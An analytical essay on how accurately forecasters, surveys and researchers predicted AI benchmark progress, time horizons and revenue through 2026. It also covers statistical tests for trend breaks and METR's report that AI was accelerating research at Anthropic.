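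The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a more direct comparison with a trend. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted how long the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

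Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That is the long-run pace METR had measured since 2019, so the median expert was in effect extending an old trend. METR's January update had already put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach nearly 6 hours by the end of the year, if it grows as fast as the 50% horizon. Much of the shortfall therefore came from using the older of the two published rates. But even the faster rate would have predicted only about 1.7 hours by 8 May, so the Mythos result was well above both trend lines. The cause could be a real jump or the large errors in such measurements.

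Todd (2026), one of the panellists, explains his own misses in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the new one and the old. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when scores grow by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%.

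The first mistake is about a trend break and the second is about arithmetic. Both led to errors in the same direction, so someone who saw only his forecast and the result could not have told them apart.

Todd's scoring also covers questions outside benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The Metaculus pattern, in which benchmark scores rise faster than expected while economic effects lag behind, therefore did not hold for revenue or use at work. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

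Scoring end-of-2026 forecasts in October exaggerates the bias, as early scoring did with the AI Impacts milestones. The end-of-2025 forecasts don't have this problem.

Superforecasters are no longer always the slowest group. In the spring 2026 survey, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for experts. They had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts since the previous summer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses another case, in which superforecasters expected AI to beat their own score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years before the experts did. Many of them thought the benchmark's design favoured AI, so an early date did not necessarily mean a high opinion of the models. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an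 interest in the comparison.)

### Breaks, failures to extrapolate and shared causes

These errors look like failures to follow or extend the available evidence. The first-round MATH forecasts in the persuasion tournament were low because superforecasters had missed a published result. Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 was lower than a straight line or a combination of existing methods would have given. The panel's time-horizon forecast matched an outdated pace. Minerva's jump in 2022 is the best candidate for a break in the trend, but only on one benchmark that was still new, and it may reflect how little effort developers had previously put into that test as much as AI progress in general.

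According to Wiblin, the broader index stayed on its existing trend in 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI only built the index later, so nobody could have extrapolated it at the time. Forecasters could therefore have been wrong even if overall capability stayed on trend and they ignored no curve they should have used.

Superforecasters also continued to underestimate benchmark progress in 2025 and 2026, after the index had sped up. If they underestimate progress both when a trend holds and after it has steepened, another underestimate has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is little evidence of a break. The size of their errors might be more informative, but comparing the periods would require similar questions with similar lead times, and few such questions exist.

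The studies also contain fewer independent errors than their number suggests. Steinhardt's contest, the persuasion tournament and the synthesis by Cotra and Piper all include MATH and MMLU. Better language models raised scores on both benchmarks and on QuALITY, and later versions of such models won the Olympiad medals.

The joint probability of the tournament's four AI results depends heavily on how related they were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000, and the experts' to one in 500. If a single cause made all four happen together, the joint probability could be as high as that of the least likely result, which is one in 43 for superforecasters and one in 12 for experts. Each group's joint probability lies between its two figures, probably much nearer the second.

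## Scored forecasts by people who extrapolate trends

People who follow AI benchmarks closely should at least notice published results. A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives some idea of how well they predict them. The website AI Digest invited people to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of that year. Of the 421 people who took part, most had found the survey through X or the site's newsletter.

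Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the answers, reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had said 2047. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Ajeya Cotra finished third.

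### The AI Digest forecasts for 2025

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain (log-odds) | Actual gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | | |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
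| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

(RE-Bench scores are not percentages. A score of 0 is the code the AI starts from, and 1 is the level human experts reached.)

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and 20 points too low on Cybench. In log-odds, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high by as much as the one for OSWorld was too low. AI made about half the expected progress on SWE-bench Verified and nearly twice the expected progress on Cybench. Faulty problems may explain some of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, since no model had ever solved about 13% of the benchmark's problems. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores are not strictly comparable.

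Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, but many of those explanations did not rely on a trend. On Cybench, where the median forecast was least accurate, people tended to write that the tasks looked hard. They also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because such scores would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. On RE-Bench, people who forecast less than 0.9 offered little more than a guess, and those who forecast more than 1.2 mostly argued that developers would train hard for such tasks. People who forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2 relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement, and the actual score fell in that range. A few forecasts were above 1.82, which seems to be the highest possible score.

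The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had reached about 25%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined median was closer than either because the two errors partly cancelled out. People who follow trends can easily make the second error, because a large jump can look like the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's own analyst wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December.

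Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about equally accurate.

Their largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so the median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. But the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Applying the same factor to the December total gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error came from the growth rate, since many respondents extrapolated a doubling or tripling each year and revenue grew almost fivefold.

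Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 86% of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, but only 58% did for revenue. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

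The public found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025 and coding agents astonishing that December. The Epoch index stayed on its existing trend that year, and the typical AI Digest respondent would have found most benchmark results unremarkable. Surprise among these respondents is therefore less likely than public surprise to be a false alarm, at least about benchmarks. It is harder to tell from 2025 whether they would be surprised when a trend really breaks.

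### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group scored the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting each category equally gives 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The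 actual best score was 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Digest's respondents had also been too optimistic about this test.

Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind it, depending on which forecast curve they are compared with. The measured horizon at an 80% success rate grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the authors had published, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced. A reader who knew only the original graph would have thought the year's progress was disappointing, although the model had been about right.

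The authors' expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had forecast late 2029 for the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his new median as mid-2028 and reports that coding agents had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months.

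Some of this change came from the authors' switch to METR's revised collection of tasks, on which the recent trend is steeper, rather than from new models. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder needed an 80% time horizon of only one year, not three, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That removes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, doublings. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total revision. This figure is rough because the forecasting model lets doublings get faster.

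### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of AI, have disagreed for years about how smoothly AI will progress. Christiano expects continuous gains that trend lines can capture, and Yudkowsky gives more weight to sudden jumps. In public exchanges in 2021 and early 2022, they looked for a question about the near future on which their predictions differed. One question they found was whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

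AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Christiano, who believes in continuous progress, was more surprised than Yudkowsky, with a surprisal of 3.6 bits compared with at most 2.6. Christiano had given the result a probability of 8%, close to the experts' average of 8.6% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

This does not show that progress was discontinuous. AI systems had been performing near gold level for months before the contest. Christiano could have been right that progress follows a smooth curve but wrong about how steep it was. Forecasters who trust a curve put most of their probability near it. If they have drawn it too low, an impressive result hurts their scores more than it hurts those of forecasters who expect jumps and so spread their probability more widely.

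The result is also weak evidence about which of them to trust. Yudkowsky's probability for it was twice Christiano's, so an observer who had rated the two views equally should now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have outscored Yudkowsky by only 0.13 bits.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. In March, she explained on Planned Obsolescence why she had come to see the forecast as much too conservative after METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February.

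The measurement does not justify such a large revision by itself. To get from five hours in late November 2025 to 24 at the end of 2026, the time horizon has to double about every 5.8 months. On that path it would have been about 6.7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so 6.7 was possible, though near the low end. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally either. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

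She gave two further reasons. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its collection would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. If it solved the other ten on half its attempts, its success rate on the 19 would be 47%, which suggests a 50% time horizon of at least about eight hours. This makes 6.7 hours look too low, but METR calculated the 12 hours from the same collection, so this is not an independent measurement.

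The other reason is more independent. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), and had converted a large game from one system to another. These jobs would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected and than the measured horizon would suggest. However, the jobs had unusually precise specifications, whereas Cotra's forecast was about METR's tasks, which are vaguer. The results support a higher forecast but don't show how much higher it should be.

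In March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. If her January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave such a result a probability of only about 1%. Much of the change came from expecting faster progress. Starting from 12 hours in February, the pace implied by her January forecast gives about 44 hours in December, slightly above her old 80th percentile. Reaching 100 hours requires a doubling time of about three and a half months. She had therefore raised both the level and the slope of her forecast, although a single noisy measurement could at most have supported a change in level.

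Cotra did not change another January forecast, which gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters, including people generally more bullish than her, had told her this seemed a bit high. In March it felt about right to her again. She no longer saw any solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out full automation by the end of the year.

The January forecast will be difficult to score at the end of the year because her median was 24 hours, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the collection of tasks she was forecasting. In March, she warned that her colleagues might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the models of late 2026.

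### Greenblatt and a series of surprises

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, lowered his expectations in August 2025 after a year of slower AI progress than he had thought plausible. That winter he raised them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE (software engineering) tasks* gives his account.

Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above what Greenblatt had expected. He did not think this meant much by itself, because some models are bound to be fairly large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 also beat his expectations. When a forecaster starts each forecast from the latest score, a second miss in the same direction suggests that he has the rate of progress wrong. Greenblatt went from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress. The evidence would be stronger if the releases were less closely related.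 Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came from one company within three months, so the same misjudgment could easily have affected both forecasts.

His clearest mistake was underestimating AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times AI's horizon on METR's task collection, but by March 2026 he thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. On such tasks an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result.

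In Greenblatt's own trials, agents given some guidance and occasional reminders did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two very large software projects. On a hard AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. An observer might have concluded that AI as a whole had leapt ahead after seeing only the software projects, or noticed nothing unusual after seeing only the research problem.

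He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. This change implies that he considered everything he had seen a little over twice as likely if automation was coming by then as if it was not. That ratio is modest for several months of surprises, but he had also seen evidence against automation by then, mainly that the models' judgement remained poor and was improving more slowly than their other abilities.

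### November 2026

On 5 November METR reported, based partly on confidential data, that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast over the past year as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current speed-up.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. They call this "very unexpected". In the forecast they had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least that size by November, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. They estimate that progress, which had lagged behind their *AI 2027* scenario throughout 2025, was now five months ahead of it. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research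 staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential version, called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Her argument is that a doubling of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Capability grows through both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If research output depends equally on labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$, then

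$$\text{output}\propto\sqrt{L\,K}$$

and with $K$ unchanged, multiplying output by 3 requires multiplying labour by 9. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the initial doubling took a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. Sustaining it may take about tenfold, because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Surprised forecasters drew different conclusions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. This made him think it much more likely that AI will soon automate that research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

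The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not surprised by the finding and thought others should not have been either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a major change of mind in response to the report is probably wise but indicates an earlier mistake. People inside the companies had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the criticism and asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say.

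Forecasters who could have predicted the report should have changed their minds before reading it. But a large update doesn't prove they made a mistake. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 4% probability happen one time in 25, so someone who makes many forecasts will sometimes have to revise one sharply.

The best reply is that outsiders could not see most of the key evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it. Public data were less clear. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when it included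 models from all developers.

Outsiders also had reason to discount what the companies told them. Anthropic had predicted that AI would match top human experts in most fields by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by then at around 6%. Anthropic had also sounded more cautious about the speed-up in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. A reader who took the public statement at face value would have been surprised by METR's figure without having ignored any available evidence.

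This reply works better for the cause of the speed-up than for its size. The *AI 2027* team made its forecast in August, before Anthropic published its estimate of at least 1.5 times, so some of the team's surprise in November was at news already six weeks old. The blogger nostalgebraist also argues that anyone could have seen the faster pace without internal data. In a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's report, he points out that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast on the ordinary Epoch index in late 2025. But he suspects that this was the same gain from training reasoning models that OpenAI had seen a year earlier. If so, people who followed the public index closely could have expected the faster pace and still had good reason to be surprised that METR attributed most of it to AI doing the research.

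Mowshowitz's lack of surprise is not evidence against a break. Someone who predicted that progress would speed up would be unsurprised when it did and surprised by a report that nothing had changed, so their lack of surprise would, if anything, fit a break better than an unbroken trend. Lack of surprise counts against a break only when it comes from people who expected the old pace to continue and would have noticed if it hadn't. We need a forecast from before the event to interpret a lack of surprise, just as we do to interpret surprise.

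## Testing the trend line itself for a break

To test a trend for a break, analysts fit a curve to the early measurements and see how far the later ones fall from it. They then check whether a curve with a break would have predicted the later ones better. Because the first curve is fitted only to the early data, its forecast doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what they expected.

The test relies on prediction because a line that is free to bend always fits existing data at least as well as a straight one. Suppose an index reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 on six equally spaced dates. The best-fitting straight line rises by 1.14 per step. A line that bends at the fifth reading, rising by 1 per step before it and 2 per step after it, passes through all six points. This perfect fit doesn't prove that the pace changed, but the bent line will predict later readings well only if it did.

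| Next two readings | Straight line predicts | Typical error | Bent line predicts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10 (the pace doubled) | 6.7, 7.8 | 1.8 | 8, 10 | 0 |
| 6, 7 (the sixth reading was a fluke) | 6.7, 7.8 | 0.7 | 8, 10 | 2.5 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared miss.)

### Epoch AI's eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on four measures. Two were ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The other two were indices that Epoch AI built, one of mathematical ability that combines several sets of problems and one based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

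It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line. The second was two unrelated lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, so that both the level and the slope could change. The third was a line that could bend once if a standard statistical criterion favoured a bend. The other five steepen continuously, ranging from an almost straight curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

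For ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves each time, until it had used all the data. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit. To check how robust the result was, it also dropped some of the data and looked at whether a different curve did best. Epoch AI describes this check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

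A company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that drew a straight line between successive record scores and sampled it daily. The main conclusions held in all four.

Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast, so the break was in both level and slope. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2.

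WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on training models for such conditions, which may be why progress on the benchmark did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break.

The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The three measures are also not independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same models and one unusually good release can raise all of them.

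Other curves that steepen predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the study is good evidence of a speed-up but does not settle its form. The form matters for forecasts because if the pace changed once in 2024, the new line should stay straight, while a continuously steepening curve implies that progress will keep accelerating without any new cause.

The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody extrapolating these measures in early 2024 had a category called "reasoning models", whose importance was well known by 2026. The category doesn't identify the cause either, because in the same few months developers began using more computing power when models answered questions, relying more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and having models write out their reasoning.

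### When the 2024 break happened

Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, before any reasoning model came out, while Wiblin dates it to that September, when the first ones did. Korenblit fitted a bent line to METR's time horizons and also found a bend in early 2024. The line was more than seven times as steep after the bend as before it, but a straight line fitted almost as well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

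The two dates may mark the same event. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year, jumps by 4 points in September 2024 and then rises by 16 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one in March 2024. An analyst who fits a connected line, which can bend but not jump, will tend to put the bend there. The early date therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

A break in the best score across all companies also doesn't mean every company sped up. nostalgebraist separated the Epoch index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025. When OpenAI pulled ahead, its trend line became almost the same as the industry's.

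The industry's trend line can bend even when no company changes pace. If one company's best model is at 130 and gains 10 points a year, and another's is at 125 and gains 15, the second company takes the lead after a year. The best available score then rises by 15 points a year instead of 10, although each company is still exactly on its own trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores and estimates how much the slope of the AECI changed, for three possible breakpoints. A summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the figures.

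| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratios differ so much because the same gain implies faster progress when it happens in less time. If Mythos was 5 points above the old line and the gap opened over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, progress was about 13 points a year faster than before. If the whole gap opened in the two months since Opus 4.6, progress was 30 points a year faster.

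A slope measured over two months is also very uncertain. If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. For scores two months apart, that gives the slope a standard deviation of 17 points a year, which is more than the old slope. Mythos's score was especially uncertain because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it.

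*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from that spring, reads the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos. At the old pace, an 8-point gain would have taken roughly six months, but the ratio of 4.28 implies over eight months of progress, a mismatch the article acknowledges. It calls the jump a likely outlier but also works out what would happen if the time horizon started doubling every month.

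Mythos seemed to be on trend on the Epoch index. Epoch AI had not published a score for it, so Todd used an outside estimate that converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale. A reader pointed out to him that the two charts therefore used the same underlying data. Their results differed partly because one compared Mythos only with earlier Anthropic models, while the other also included models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index, so a model that merely caught up would have broken Anthropic's trend but not the industry's.

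Todd set out several possible causes, which imply different futures:

- The score might be a fluke, in which case the next ones should fall on the old line.
- Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing the size of its models at that rate, so this would be a level jump.
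- Models might have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Either would produce a slope change.

Todd thought a fluke or a large training run were the most plausible explanations. Anthropic's researchers, when surveyed, estimated on average that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress, and Todd suspected that the true gain was much smaller. Anthropic also reported that the researchers behind Mythos had made their advances without significant help from the earlier, weaker models available at the time. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research but gave no details that an outsider could check.

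Todd also listed results that would help decide the question. One was Mythos's 80% time horizon, which he thought should be around six hours if Anthropic's index was right. In May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half that. It was still well ahead of the old trend, as the forecasting panel's record showed, so it pointed to a jump, but a smaller one than Anthropic's index had.

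Another of his tests was whether the next large releases would also be above trend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was on the old trend line. This was weaker evidence against a slope change than it appeared. Anthropic must have developed the two models at about the same time, so Mythos could not have helped much with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also seems to be a smaller model, so comparing it with Mythos mixes the effect of size with any change over time.

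By July, one later result also fitted the old pace, and Wiblin leaned towards the view that an unusually large model had caused a one-time jump. That view was reasonable given the public data.

### Why the verdict changed in November

METR's report of 5 November compared progress at Anthropic since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main figure, as given in Bot Mutiny, is that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

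METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that these scores rule out a jump at Mythos with no other change, a possibility that the public models' scores alone left open. The conclusion had begun to change before METR's report, because Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model already included an estimate of about 1.7 for the ratio.

The two explanations had also become easier to tell apart over time. The table assumes an old pace of 15 points a year and shows Anthropic's gain since October 2025 in three cases: a 5-point jump in April 2026, a pace that doubled in October 2025, and the April jump followed by a smaller increase in pace.

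| Months since October 2025 | Old pace | Jump only | Jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 9 | 11.3 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 20 | 24.7 | 30 |

In April, the line for the jump and the line for the doubled pace were only 2.5 points apart, which is close to ordinary scatter. By October they were 10 points apart. A single result in July that fell a few points below the faster line could easily have looked like a return to the old pace.

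The figure of 1.63 comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), for which dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart with different groups of models. dprkay found that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a moderate speed-up also fit the data quite well. On this reading, the people who saw a jump in the spring correctly identified it, and their only mistake was expecting the old pace to return.

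Some of the internal scores may also be less independent than they look. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. Each unreleased model differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, the two unreleased models add little information about the slope.

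METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in one calculation. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. METR also wrote that it would not be surprised by a true ratio nearer 1.3 or 3, which is a judgement about all the evidence.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The ratio may also have fallen because OpenAI had already sped up by October 2025, as nostalgebraist's analysis suggests. The earlier period in the combined data would then include some of the faster progress, making the later period look less exceptional.

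The choice of baseline can affect whether a safety threshold is met. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra summarises as capabilities advancing, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thought it already had. The same measurements could fall short of the threshold if the baseline included some AI-assisted progress.

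Outsiders can check only part of this, because METR could not publish most of its key evidence. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. One team member declined a job offer received from Anthropic during this period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

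METR's finding is also narrower than news coverage suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only performance on well-specified tasks. METR calls the link between that performance and broader real-world ability uncertain.

### Different series, different breaks

METR's other November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is 1.9 times as fast as METR's original estimate of seven months, but only 1.2 times as fast as its January estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. Even the smaller difference may come partly from the longer tasks METR had added.

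Two days later, OpenAI published a language model's pretraining loss, a measure that companies usually keep secret. This loss, measured after the first stage of training, is the model's average surprisal at each successive piece of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use this measure to set shared safety standards.

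The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the break does not depend on that model.

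The ratio is so large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Capability rose a great deal in that time. Anyone who used OpenAI's loss to look for trend breaks would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and reported a break in 2026 instead.

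The measurements are also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, and may not have corrected for this. It also acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists the comparisons he used.

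| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
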